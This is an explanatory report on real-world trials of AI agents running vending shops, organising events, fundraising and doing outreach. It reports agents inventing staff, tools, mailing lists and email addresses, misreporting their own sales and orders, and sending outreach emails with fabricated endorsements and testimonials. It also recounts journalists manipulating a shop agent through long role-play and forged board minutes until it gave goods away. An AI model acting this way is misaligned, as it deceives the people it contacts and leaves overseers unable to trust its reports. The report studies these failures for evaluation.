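Three incidents from the second phase are relevant to how well the agents dealt with people. In the first, an employee told Claudius that people were taking items from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then asked the employee to become its security officer and began negotiating an hourly wage.

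Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that its offer of $10 an hour was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius backed off, saying that the CEO would have to approve the hire anyway. It had taken the first steps in recruiting, finding a job that needed a person and making someone an offer, without checking the law or its own authority.

The second incident happened during a vote Claudius held to choose Seymour Cash's name, which employees set out to rig. One employee claimed that Tim Cook, the head of Apple, had told him that all of Apple's employees supported his suggestion, and Claudius added 164,000 votes for it.

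Claudius was supposed to be running a vote on a name. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague claimed that their whole part of the organization had voted for it. Claudius accepted this without evidence. It then confused choosing a name with choosing a CEO and announced that Mihir had won the job. Anthropic says the people overseeing the project had to take back control. Petersson remembers the human CEO resigning the next day.

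In the third incident, an engineer asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. If the market price in January differed, one side would pay the other the difference. Neither agent saw a problem. Another employee then told them about the Onion Futures Act of 1958, a US law that bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan.

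Many human shopkeepers would not have heard of that law either. But the CEO was there to catch Claudius's mistakes, and it missed this one too. Models may also know a rule and fail to apply it. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that a model will correctly say something is illegal if asked directly, but may not notice the problem while someone is talking it into breaking the law.

The agents did respond to correction. A single comment from an employee stopped both the hiring and the onion deal. That helps when the supervisor wants to prevent harm, but a criminal supervising the same agent could correct its mistakes just as easily.

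### Three weeks in a newsroom

By late 2025, few of Anthropic's employees were still trying to trick Claudius, so in mid-November the company lent the system to outsiders at the Wall Street Journal. Joanna Stern, who ran the trial there, described it in an article that also appeared in the Greek newspaper To Vima.

The machine was a cabinet with a refrigerator attached and a touchscreen for payment. It had no sensors or locks, so the agent could not tell what was inside. Stern unpacked the deliveries, filled the shelves and recorded the stock.

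The newsroom started with the first version of Claudius, which ran on Sonnet 3.7. Claudius followed its rules while only a few colleagues could use it. Then the Journal opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists. One of them, Katherine Long, persuaded Claudius over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in the basement of Moscow State University. Claudius announced that everything would be free for a day.

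Another journalist, Rob Barry, told Claude that it had broken a Journal rule, which he had invented, about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. He demanded that it stop charging for goods, and it set all prices to zero. Around the same time, it approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, and gave them away. It was soon more than $1,000 in debt. It also told a colleague of Stern's that it had left cash for her beside the machine, and Stern found her looking for the money.

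After a week, the Journal switched to the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. For a while the agents turned down discounts and special requests. Long then produced a document describing the business as a public-benefit corporation devoted to fun for the Journal's staff. She added fake minutes of a board meeting at which the directors had suspended the CEO's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius told Cash, and after the two agents discussed it, Cash accepted the decision and everything was free again.

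The two versions are hard to compare because the journalists had had plenty of practice by the second week. Backlund had seen a similar pattern at other machines. Tricks that took one or two messages usually failed, while attempts that built up a story over ten or more messages seemed to succeed every time.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have lost track of its goals as its memory filled with conversation. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, added that this model had fewer safeguards than the Claude that customers use. The Journal's trial could not test either explanation.

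Claudius also had few ways to check what it was told. A human manager who received those minutes would probably have phoned someone on the board. The journalists also enjoyed working against the agent. Helpers who wanted its project to succeed would have less reason to forge documents, so the trial may exaggerate how easily such a project would fail. Still, it suggests that one hostile member with some free time could disrupt a group run by one of these agents.

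### Seven machines and no meaningful profit

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. By then, six models had run the machines and more than 500 people had used them. Together the machines had taken in over $14,000, or about $2,000 each. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help.

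The report partly overlaps with Project Vend as evidence, since some of its transcripts mention a business called Vendings and Stuff, the name of Anthropic's shop. The report was too early to include the later improvements at Anthropic or the newsroom trial.

In one transcript, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "Happy Hour" and offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. Another customer asked to buy a thousand of these credits, and the agent agreed to sell him $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It then let him use some of that credit to pay the $1,000. During the same promotion, it agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. When someone asked whether the business could afford this, the agent calculated that it had promised about $493,345 worth of goods for $40. It asked Andon Labs for advice and then cancelled the orders.

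According to the report, reminders about profit from staff or friendly customers helped keep agents on track. The Happy Hour shows why agents needed these reminders, since the agent could do the arithmetic but did so only after a person raised the question.

Some agents invented things to satisfy the person they were talking to. When Petersson asked who made sure that prices were fair, an agent running on a small OpenAI model described a pricing team that did not exist. He asked for names and it supplied four, although its reasoning just beforehand included a reminder not to make up real names. An agent running on GPT-5 described a tool it did not have for filling Amazon shopping carts. When Backlund questioned this, it gave the tool's name and settings. He then warned that Andon Labs might shut it down, and it offered to stop filling carts but did not admit that it had invented the tool.

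Nearly all the deception Andon Labs found was of this kind. The agents could make up plausible details quickly, but they mostly did it to get through a conversation, with no visible plan for when the customer's order failed to arrive.

Andon Labs looked for signs that the agents were seeking power. Staff read the agents' Slack messages and used other language models to search the agents' reasoning and notes, including notes the agents had been told were private. None of the agents refused maintenance or tried to avoid being shut down. In one deployment, two operations agents worked under a CEO for months, and neither tried to overrule or get around the CEO.

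The CEO agent also overreacted once when customers wanted refunds and Andon Labs' staff did not answer for a while. In its reasoning, it wrote at length in capital letters about a "nuclear payment apocalypse", and it created many pointless notes and tasks. The staff were only slow to reply, which is common in projects with human helpers.

Human checks prevented some of the worst outcomes. One agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing language-processing algorithms, because a customer claimed to have a million dollars to spend on them. A person reviewed the email and stopped it. At another machine, someone copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and got the agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person had to approve every final purchase.

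### The shop in 2026

Anthropic does not appear to have published a report on a third phase. The shop was still running in 2026, and by then Andon Labs had opened larger businesses with paid staff. In the interview with Latent Space, Backlund said Claudius and Cash were using the latest Sonnet model and had divided the work well. Cash handled new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius handled daily requests and was less likely to quote too low a price. One interviewer called the shop profitable, and the founders did not correct him, but they gave no figures.

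The agents could now buy things from sites such as Amazon themselves, which led to a new kind of mistake. Cash told Claudius not to buy an item because Cash would order it. Claudius had already started the checkout and reported the purchase right after Cash's message. Cash replied that this was the third time Claudius had not followed its orders, and that they would have to talk about Claudius's job.

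Petersson made a stronger claim at a conference in June. He said that after six months the office machine was doing so well that it had become a little boring, and that he now doubted people could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He co-founded the company that runs the machine, and he did not cite a comparison with a human shopkeeper. The machine may also have become boring partly because customers lost interest in tricking it.

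Before the conference, about 25 journalists at Fortune tested another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, whose job was to buy supplies for attendees. It refused requests for firearms and marijuana. One editor forged a letter on hotel stationery that named senior Fortune staff, and Vendo rejected that too. This was a better result than at the Journal, though a single forged letter is a much weaker test than days of persuasion.

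Vendo had more trouble with the number of requests. It lost track of several orders and wrote in its notes that it had obtained items when it had not. The night before the conference, it ordered everything in a rush, and the goods arrived just in time. Petersson said the agent is very good with a single task but gets overwhelmed when people ask it for a hundred things at once.

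## Organizing a public event with volunteers

Andon Labs restocked the office shops regardless of how the agent behaved. The agents in the AI Village had no such guaranteed help when they set out to hold a public event in 2025. They had to persuade strangers to attend and find someone willing to host the evening in a park.

### How the Village works

AI Digest has run the Village every weekday since 1 April 2025. The Village began with four agents working two hours a day, and AI Digest has since added agents and extended the hours. The agents share a group chat and usually work toward the same goal.

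Binksmith describes the set-up in *How the AI Village works*. Each agent has its own internet-connected computer and a Google account, so it can send email and sign in to many websites. Before each action, such as clicking a point on the screen or writing to the other agents, it receives its own notes, the latest chat messages and a screenshot.

After every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to write down whatever it chooses to remember. The agent then starts a new session with those notes as its memory. When the notes grow too long, it has to condense them.

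AI Digest now sends the agents one to four steering messages a week, in addition to the message that sets the goal. Far more people could message the agents from April to August 2025, when the chat was open to anyone watching. Visitors solved problems for the agents, sent them on random errands and sometimes trolled them. AI Digest closed the chat once newer models could manage without this help.

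Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, describes it in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* as closer to a field site than to a controlled experiment. AI Digest changes the models, the rules and the amount of human help as it goes along, which makes it hard to compare one goal with the next.

### Twenty-six days looking for a venue

People influenced the 2025 goal from the start. The agents had just raised money for charity, and AI Digest let them choose what to do next. They wanted to write an interactive story. When staff hinted that this was a little unambitious, the agents combined the story idea with a suggestion from Twitter to organize an event for 100 people.

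Within hours, GPT-4.1 had written the whole story, *Resonance*, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had begun turning it into slides. Gemini 2.5 Pro made illustrations but failed to share most of them, and the other agents ignored one that reached them. OpenAI's o3 started looking for a venue in the San Francisco area, using a budget it had made up.

By AI Digest's count, the agents sent eight emails to venues over the next 26 days. Sonnet sent three, o3 sent one, and Claude Opus 4, which joined partway through, sent four. Sonnet negotiated with one venue before finding out it cost $7,500. The agents had no money, so they turned to free spaces such as the Oakland library.

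AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), a timeline written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, lists further obstacles. One hall required applications 30 days ahead, and others required permits or nonprofit status. The library's free room closed at 5:30 on Saturdays, but the agents had planned to start at 7.

The agents worked only two hours each weekday, so the 26 days gave them at most 40 working hours. The team of four averaged one email every five hours. Visitors in the chat took up some of the remaining time by asking the agents to send emails about budgies and look at pictures of cats, or by promoting a "Liberation protocol" for AI systems.

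After three to four weeks, staff told the agents to give up on venues, pick a public park and concentrate on getting people to come. o3 immediately chose Dolores Park in San Francisco.

The agents needed to use a park once they learned they had no budget, but they changed the plan only after staff told them to. AI Digest suspects that the search would have gone better if one of the Claude models had led it, since o3 also invented a phone and a contact list. The Claude models made up less, but they tended to believe what o3 told them and write it into their notes.

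### A mailing list that never existed

The contact list did the most damage. o3 claimed to have a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the missing names.

Several people repeatedly told the agents that the list had never existed, but they kept searching. Opus tried to rebuild it from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the Village's help desk. Sonnet's version included the three venues it had written to, and o3's included some local media outlets.

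Staff also had to correct the agents' mistaken belief that their sign-up form had received responses that were then lost. In a message quoted in the timeline, a staff member explained that one agent had probably hallucinated this and that all the agents had then recorded it.

The agents' note-taking helps explain why such a mistake lasts. Kozobarich points out that when an agent repeatedly summarizes its memory, it keeps its conclusions but loses its doubts about them. An agent that reads "find the 93-person list" in its notes can't see that the number had no source. If its colleagues are looking for the list too, their searching seems to confirm that the list exists.

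Kozobarich describes what may well be the same case, in which agents hallucinated a document and interpreted people's denials as gaslighting. The agents cited their logs as evidence, but the logs showed only that the agents had searched. An agent later wrote in a history of the Village that the group had chosen to trust its collective experience over what the authorities said.

At Anthropic's shop, one comment from an employee stopped an illegal onion contract. Correcting the agents in the Village was harder because each had its own notes, so one agent could bring back a mistake that another had dropped.

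Meanwhile, the agents nearly missed the people who really had signed up. Links to their form kept failing, partly because o3 shared URLs with the end cut off, until visitors taught the agents to paste links instead of typing them from memory. Two days before the event, the agents thought nobody was coming. Then, according to the timeline, Opus opened the form and found eight responses.

### A host with three unanswered emails

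AI Digest's staff found someone to livestream the event but left the agents to find a host. Opus emailed two people who had signed up, and both agreed. Sonnet had already asked on Twitter, where it had more than 400 followers, and received an offer from Larissa Schiavo. She was working with Eleos AI Research, an organization that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve rights.

Three people were therefore willing to host at very short notice. The agents recruited well, though they were asking for only about an hour in a public park for a harmless purpose, and the people who saw the request were already interested in AI.

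In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo describes offering to help on 17 June, the day before the event. Sonnet replied within 15 minutes with the time, the exact spot in the park and a description of her job, which was to read the story aloud, take votes on how it should continue and lead a short discussion. It estimated that 20 to 25 people would attend. It also promised a step-by-step guide, which never arrived.

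When Schiavo had not replied after 17 minutes, the agents considered sending her an urgent follow-up. They had listed her as their "PRIMARY HOPE", which filled her with dread but also appealed to her vanity. For a moment she felt that she alone could save the day. She thought the flattery was probably unintentional, but was struck by how well it worked on her.

She then sent three emails in just over an hour. She asked for the guide, said she was free to talk, and confirmed that she would be there at 6:30 the next day. The agents had gone offline without her knowing, so nobody replied.

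The agents came back online at 6 p.m. on the day of the event. At 6:08 Schiavo received the slides, two posters and a broken QR code, which left her 22 minutes to get to the park. She brought a satellite internet connection and a laptop, and used her earphones as a microphone. At times o3 insisted that it could phone her, or go to the park and read the story itself.

After the audience's first vote, the slide that was supposed to continue the story made no sense. Schiavo reported this in the chat, and the agents edited the slides until she could carry on. Later they decided to thank her with food and tried several delivery sites, but they had no credit card. By coincidence, runners having a picnic nearby had ordered too much cheese pizza and gave the group the leftovers.

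Schiavo had expected other people to ignore the request as spam, or to agree and then drop out. She turned up without a confirmation partly because she takes her commitments seriously. Many volunteers would have stayed home after three unanswered emails, so the agents depended heavily on her conscientiousness. But they needed only one such volunteer, and they found her with a single tweet.

Most of the audience were people Schiavo knew, including one of her bosses and her fiancé, along with others interested in AI safety. One person said they had flown in from Austin. It is unclear how many of the 23 came because of the agents' promotion and how many would have come to anything she hosted.

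### A second event, with a budget and an organizer

On 8 June 2026, AI Digest asked four newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6) to organize another event. Staff retired the fine-tuned leader used for the Village's previous goal and let the agents design the event themselves, as long as people could attend it at a venue in San Francisco.

They also gave the agents a week of Schiavo's time and $1,000, which she could spend at their request. According to the message reproduced in AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), Schiavo would be on call from nine to five. She could object to the agents' plans or suggest alternatives, but she was there to support their aims, not her own.

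The rest of that page is a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and AI Digest warns that it may contain inaccuracies. The same model was one of the Village's agents that week, working on a different goal. Its judgment in the summary is sometimes odd, as when it concludes by praising the "mathematical perfection" of a file frozen at 360 minutes during a 180-minute event.

Neither Schiavo nor any of the guests appears to have published an account of the evening. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* lists the group's posts, including its highlights from July 2026, but has no recap of the evening by a person.

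People also wrote about the 2025 event, so its machine-written timeline can be checked against their accounts. The timeline gets the main events right, but it gives the attendance as about 25 and puts the search for the mailing list before the choice of a park, while AI Digest's human-written recap puts the search afterwards. The machine-written summary of the 2026 event is therefore probably right about the main events, though its exact times and figures are less certain.

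### Fast on paper, slow on stage

In 2026, GPT-5.5 proposed a "Human × AI Field Day" and Opus 4.8 proposed a showcase and meetup. The agents merged the two ideas before Schiavo joined the chat. She offered them two venues, and they chose the smaller, The Fold, which holds about 150 people. She signed the rental agreement, and by mid-afternoon on the first day the venue was paid for and a sign-up page was online for the event on Saturday, 13 June.

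Better models don't account for all of this speed. In 2025 the agents had to find a free room with no local contacts, while in 2026 an experienced organizer with money to spend gave them two options. Still, the 2026 agents used the help well. Opus 4.8 noticed that the venue's address had 29th Street instead of 26th before the mistake could spread to every flyer.

During the week, the agents wrote schedules, food plans, signs and templates for messages to volunteers. Claude Fable 5 joined on the second day and went through the plans as "Sam", an imaginary shy guest who would not ask for help. It found an activity where Sam would have got stuck and a sign with outdated times, and the team fixed both that day. Fable 5 also built a web app for the guests, which Schiavo tested.

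The agents produced so many documents that Schiavo asked them to remove the duplication, and they cut their plans to one main file. When she objected to their rule against QR codes on printed material, they dropped it within an hour. This correction was easier than the one in 2025, since the agents had to change a decision rather than a false memory, but it shows that an organizer could steer them.

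Without such an organizer, agents' plans can become too complicated. Kozobarich describes older Village agents brainstorming a scavenger hunt for people. In five minutes they had added time capsules around the world, a data dashboard and a schedule covering 24 time zones, and the project collapsed. The 2026 team had a fixed date and someone who could tell them a plan was too complicated.

Schiavo still had to do the physical work. She did the shopping, went to FedEx when her printer broke, and tested the microphones, projector and Wi-Fi at the venue. Two of her friends agreed to help with the demonstrations and games, and she asked the agents to write them a one-page guide. Opus 4.8 wrote it within minutes, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did the same job separately. The agents duplicated each other's work several times that day.

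Just after midnight on the day of the event, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 under a US export control directive, so the other four agents continued without it. They could not see the room properly, and they spoke to the guests through text-to-speech software.

The doors opened at 7. At 7:14 Schiavo asked the agents to put instructions for running the show at the top of her to-do list, and Opus 4.8 added them. She had far more to work with than in 2025, but she again got some of her instructions at the last minute.

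The agents had rehearsed one sequence in under two and a half minutes without a mistake. In front of an audience they were slower:

- When Schiavo gave the first cue at 7:30, Opus 4.8 was busy rewriting its notes and took 69 seconds to respond.
- The agents had to repeat their welcome because they had left out the command that turned text into speech.
- Schiavo had to call Kimi K2.6 twice before it gave its line.
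- Kimi fell silent again in the next demonstration, and Schiavo suggested that the others improvise.

At least two of these delays came from the way the Village handles memory. Kimi explained afterwards that it had paused mid-demonstration to consolidate its notes. Developers could easily prevent this during a show. One agent suggested the simpler remedy of having another agent step in after about 30 seconds of silence.

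The agents had more success covering for each other in writing. Shortly before the doors opened, Opus 4.8 noticed two pieces of spam on a web page that guests would see projected on a wall. Gemini 3.5 Flash was in charge of the page but had paused. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was working on another goal in a different chat room, read about the problem and removed the spam.

The agents had more trouble identifying what they saw on camera. When a guest called Toshi held up a coat hanger, three agents confidently misidentified it, one as a utility knife, one as a piece of cloth or a strap, and one as a blank white rectangle. Toshi also complained that the event felt generic, and Opus 4.8 replied that the agents had played it safe because they couldn't see the room.

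More than 70 people signed up, and 15 came. The guests added 13 contributions to the projected page, including haiku and ideas for events. The bakery misspelled "field" on the event's cake.

### Who did what

The table separates the agents' work from what people did for them. It lists Schiavo with the volunteers for both events, although AI Digest assigned her to the agents in 2026.

| Task | Event | Agents | AI Digest staff | Volunteers and other people |
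|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 2025 | Chose to write an interactive story | Suggested that a story alone was unambitious | Suggested a 100-person event on Twitter |
| | 2026 | Combined two of their own proposals | Asked for an event at a San Francisco venue | Schiavo suggested the page for guests' contributions |
| Venue | 2025 | Sent eight emails; chose Dolores Park | Told them to stop searching and pick a park | A visitor offered to phone the library |
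| | 2026 | Chose between two venues; caught an error in the address | Provided a budget | Schiavo found the options, signed the agreement and tested the room |
| Money | 2025 | Had none; invented a budget | None for the event | Schiavo brought her own equipment; runners gave away pizza |
| | 2026 | Could ask Schiavo to buy things | Provided $1,000 | Schiavo did the shopping |
| Promotion | 2025 | Posted on Twitter; made a sign-up form | None reported | Visitors reported broken links and explained how to paste them |
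| | 2026 | Wrote a newsletter item and designed printed material | Sent out the newsletter | Schiavo made header images |
| Hosting | 2025 | Wrote the story; recruited the host | Found someone to livestream | Schiavo read the story and counted votes |
| | 2026 | Spoke to the guests and answered questions | Supplied the text-to-speech tool | Schiavo ran the show, with two friends helping |
| Rescue from errors | 2025 | Repaired the story during the event | Corrected the false memory of lost sign-ups | Visitors denied that the mailing list existed; Schiavo reported the broken slide |
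| | 2026 | Fixed printed material, removed spam and covered for a silent agent | Software prompted agents that had stopped | Schiavo repeated cues and suggested improvising |

People did all the physical work at both events, but the kind of help they gave the agents changed. In 2025 they mostly helped fix problems, which the agents had often caused themselves. In 2026 people provided much of what the agents needed before the agents started, and the agents caught more of their own mistakes.

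### Why attendance does not rank the events

The 2025 models had 23 guests at their event, and the 2026 models had 15. Two days before their event, the 2025 models knew of only eight sign-ups, while the 2026 models had more than 70. At least three-quarters of the people who signed up in 2026 did not attend, but this is weak evidence about the agents' performance without knowing how many no-shows are normal for a free event.

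The conditions also differed in ways that could easily account for a difference of eight guests. The first event had the advantage of novelty, and anyone in the park could wander over to it. The agents began promoting it in earnest only about eight days beforehand, once they had a location. The second event had about five days of promotion, but AI Digest's newsletter advertised it, and sign-ups had reached 37 by the morning after the newsletter went out.

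The agents of 2026 were also less free to promote their event than those of 2025. The earlier agents could send tweets and emails as they liked, though they often failed to send them. The 2026 agents needed staff approval before contacting people or posting on sites meant for people, and staff approved only messages that would be of substantial value to the recipient. Binksmith says AI Digest introduced the rule because agents often overestimated how much their messages would help anyone.

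AI Digest could have learned more by asking guests how they heard about each event and whether they knew Schiavo. A fair ranking would need two teams of agents with the same host, budget, time and rules for contacting people, and preferably a team of people as well. Even then, one event per team would be too few, since a rainy evening or a popular concert could change attendance more than the choice of model would.

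The two events also tested different skills. In 2025 the agents had to find someone willing to work for them, which they did with an email and a tweet. In 2026 AI Digest gave the agents an experienced host, who brought in two friends. The newer agents were better at preparing work for their helpers, but the 2026 event didn't test whether they could recruit any.

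## Raising money, selling goods and recruiting participants

For several other goals, the agents in the AI Village needed money or time from people who had not been assigned to help them. Between April 2025 and April 2026, they ran two charity appeals, competed to sell merchandise, recruited people for a study, and wrote to hundreds of charities and journalists. The results varied widely, and the agents' skill explains only part of the variation.

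### Two thousand dollars with people in the chat

The Village's first goal, in April 2025, was to choose a charity and raise as much money as possible for it. The agents chose Helen Keller International and later added the Malaria Consortium for donors in the European Union. Shoshannah Tekofsky, who reviews the Village's goals for AI Digest, reports in *Season 1 Recap* that the agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium over 30 days, a total of $1,984.

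Claude Sonnet 3.7 did most of the work. It set up the donation page, tweeted regularly, took questions from the public, sent a press release and wrote a post for a forum about effective giving. According to AI Digest, its most popular tweets were a parody in which mosquito executives panicked about donations to prevent malaria. The other agents achieved less. Reddit suspended o1 for being a bot, and GPT-4o kept pausing itself until AI Digest replaced it.

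Visitors to the chat both helped and distracted the agents, and did so again before the park event. Sonnet knew that thanking donors encourages them to give again, so it wrote a thank-you email, but sent it to an address it had made up. A person had to explain that the address did not exist and that debugging would not help.

The appeal raised $257 within a week, according to Digital Watch's *Virtual AI agents tested in social good experiment*. Tekofsky later wrote that donations came mainly from people watching the agents. The total therefore partly reflects curiosity about the experiment.

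### Five hundred dollars from stronger models

On 2 April 2026, AI Digest marked the Village's first anniversary by setting the same goal again. The new team included Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two more models joined towards the end. The agents chose Doctors Without Borders and raised $510 from 17 donors, according to AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026). The donation platform's page, *AI Village Turns 1* (2026), lists $505 from 16 supporters, against a goal of $5,000.

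These agents produced far more than the 2025 team had. They built a 29-page campaign site, made two videos, wrote a quiz and a memory game, and promised donors a poem once the total reached $500. But their target was too low, because they believed the 2025 team had raised only $232, a figure from an old page of Sonnet's. In a post titled *WE DID IT! $232 Benchmark Crushed*, Gemini 3.1 Pro celebrated reaching $235 from six donors and asked other agents to tell their humans to donate. Staff corrected the mistake when the appeal had raised about $300. The agents then raised about $210 more, so the low target was probably not what held them back.

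Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the lower total mainly to a lack of attention. Fewer people followed the agents this time, partly because visitors could no longer chat with them. By 2026 many people also used AI agents at work, so a fundraiser run by agents was less novel.

The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents. They had just spent a week on social networks for agents and kept using them during the appeal. On one of these, a small blogging platform called ClawPrint, Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. GPT-5.4 gained barely ten followers on Twitter, where Sonnet 3.7 had gained hundreds the year before.

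The agents could do little about the closed chat or the faded novelty, but they chose to advertise to an audience that had no money of its own. Kozobarich adds that they worried people would not trust an appeal run by AI. They therefore put more work into showing that the donation links were genuine than into finding donors.

Tekofsky's explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it. The models, the charity, the chat, the public's interest and the rules on contacting strangers all changed between the two appeals. Gemini 3.1 Pro's account, *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (2026), reports that the team was still waiting for staff to review several outreach requests and that a bug in the approval tool had lost a day's worth of requests.

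AI Digest could have separated some of these causes by running the 2026 team twice, once with visitors in the chat and once without. That still would not show whether people would have done better under the same rules. Another appeal for the same charity on the same platform, *NetHackathon X is raising money for Doctors Without Borders*, collected $1,050 from 15 supporters. Its organizers had a different audience, so the comparison is weak evidence about skill, but it suggests that 17 donors is not unusually low for a small online appeal.

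The agents still had some human help in 2026. A supporter with the username Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed it couldn't do. Minuteandone also reported broken links, suggested making a game, and complained that the site's automatic thank-you letters felt like lying because the agents hadn't written them. The agents acted on each point.

### A contest to sell merchandise

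In late June 2025, between the two appeals, AI Digest had four agents compete to make the most profit from online shops. The agents designed products such as T-shirts and stickers, and the company Printful printed and shipped them to order. When the contest ended in July, staff checked the agents' accounts and announced the results, which AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) reproduces.

| Agent | Orders | Sales | Profit |
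|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 8 | $198 | $68 |
| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 |
| Total | 44 | $979 | $255 |

Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports total sales of $200. The agents' sales actually came to almost $1,000, and the $200 figure is much closer to their combined profit.

The agents had trouble keeping track of their sales. o3 thought it had sold nothing, although it had eight orders. An agent that does not know about an order cannot answer questions about it or learn what sells. AI Digest's machine-written summary, *Create your own merch store*, repeats o3's mistake, credits Opus with 40 orders and claims that Gemini never managed to list a product.

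Viewers could still write in the chat until AI Digest closed it midway through the contest. They solved CAPTCHAs for the agents, and one viewer worked out that Opus had been unable to create its shop for more than an hour because the shop's name was too long. Others invented market news, such as a 225% surge in squirrel merchandise, and the agents treated it as real. Gemini switched to squirrel designs and then to bears. The published results give only final totals, so they don't show whether sales fell after the chat closed.

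Opus promoted its shop with more than 25 articles on Telegraph, a site where anyone can publish without an account. Several advertised a "mystery discount" of 38.5% that did not exist. o3 tested the offer by going through Opus's checkout and published an article debunking it. Opus then presented the debunking as part of the mystery. Opus sold the most, but it also published the most, so it is unclear whether the false offer attracted any buyers.

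At least some of the customers were fans. Most of the T-shirts came in only one size because the agents had not noticed that they had to select each size separately. When only extra-small was on sale, one viewer bought a shirt that did not fit, whereas an ordinary shopper would probably have gone elsewhere.

### A study with nothing to compare

In September 2025, AI Digest asked six agents to design, run and write up an experiment on people. The agents decided to study how much people trust an AI's recommendations. Claude Opus 4.1 planned 18 versions across five scenarios and calculated that the experiment needed 126 participants, seven per version.

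The agents lacked the means to carry out their plans. Tekofsky's *Research Robots* describes Sonnet 3.7 inventing rooms, time slots and human staff for the sessions. Some drafts promised participants payment, confidentiality and ethics board approval, none of which the agents could provide. The project's staff sent three messages to stop the agents from misleading people and suggested a design without these promises. GPT-5 separately wrote a survey that promised payment and ethics review, but never shared it.

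Recruitment was difficult. According to a machine-written account, AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, CAPTCHAs, suspended accounts and security filters kept the agents off most of the sites they tried. Opus wrote to more than 25 professors and got almost no response. Staff reminded the agents that they could use Twitter, email and human helpers, and Tekofsky reports that these worked best. Sonnet sent emails, mostly to invented addresses, and then posted the survey on Twitter. Thirty-nine people took part, many of them men aged 25 to 34 with college degrees.

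When Opus exported the answers, it found that the survey had never assigned anyone to a version. The survey had a question about the last digit of each person's birth year, which was supposed to determine their version, but nobody had set up the step that used the digit. All 39 people had answered the same questions, so the agents had no control condition or other second group for comparison.

The agents got 39 strangers to fill in a survey without pay, which is a real result. But the survey took each person only a few minutes, and the agents wasted that time because they had not tested it properly. After a mistake like this, the leader of a volunteer team would have to ask people to redo the work. The goal ended before the agents had to do so, so it is unknown how many would have agreed.

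### Three hundred emails

The agents made their most ambitious attempt to reach strangers in October and November 2025. AI Digest first asked them to reduce global poverty, and Opus 4.1 built a website that helps people check which benefits they can claim. Reddit blocked the agents' attempts to promote it there, so they emailed more than 50 organizations in one day, according to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025). The next day they sent reminders with "TODAY ONLY" deadlines, although a charity might take weeks to consider such a proposal.

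Only one charity, Heifer International, replied to the agents, and it turned them down. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, traces how the agents' account of this reply changed. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had at least looked at the tool, and told the other agents that this counted as "social proof". Later emails claimed that Heifer found the tool valuable, then that it had tested the tool, and finally that it was using it around the world. Kozobarich quotes a claim that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

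Opus 4.1 had received its own refusal from Heifer and interpreted it correctly. Its notes contained both the refusal and Sonnet's claim of social proof, yet it repeated the claim. As with the imaginary mailing list before the park event, an agent kept a colleague's statement in its notes, but this time the agents passed the statement on to outsiders.

The agents' next goal was to make a popular word puzzle, and they wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts about it. The emails were mostly accurate at first, but after five to ten of them the agents started to make things up. They claimed that teachers used the puzzle in class, quoted testimonials from nonexistent people and invented visitor numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organizations had adopted the game. AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*, another machine-written summary, reports that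 29% of healthcare organizations clicked on the agents' link. That figure is doubtful because the agents were making false claims about such organizations at the time.

In two weeks, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails for the two projects. Most contained false claims, but only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses. GPT-5 sent seven emails with similar falsehoods, while Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven that were truthful.

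Tekofsky found no sign in the Claude models' reasoning that they meant to lie in these emails. For her later review of 2025, AI Digest examined 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning across the Village and found 64 cases in which an agent stated that it would fabricate something and then did so. The agents therefore made most of the false claims in the Village without stating a plan to deceive, though a charity that received one would still have been misled.

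### What false claims might cost a leader

Exaggeration can help someone recruit, because a volunteer is more likely to join a project that seems popular, and a charity may take a tool more seriously if it hears that another charity uses it. But people who discover that a leader misled them may leave, warn others or stop believing the leader's true statements. Any of the charities the agents wrote to could have contacted Heifer and learned that it had turned the tool down.

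None of these trials measured that harm. Most of the emails never arrived, and the goals lasted a few weeks at most. AI Digest then told the agents not to send unsolicited messages, so nobody saw how recipients would have responded to a second or third message. The trials don't show a benefit either, since the only charity that answered had refused before the agents began citing it.

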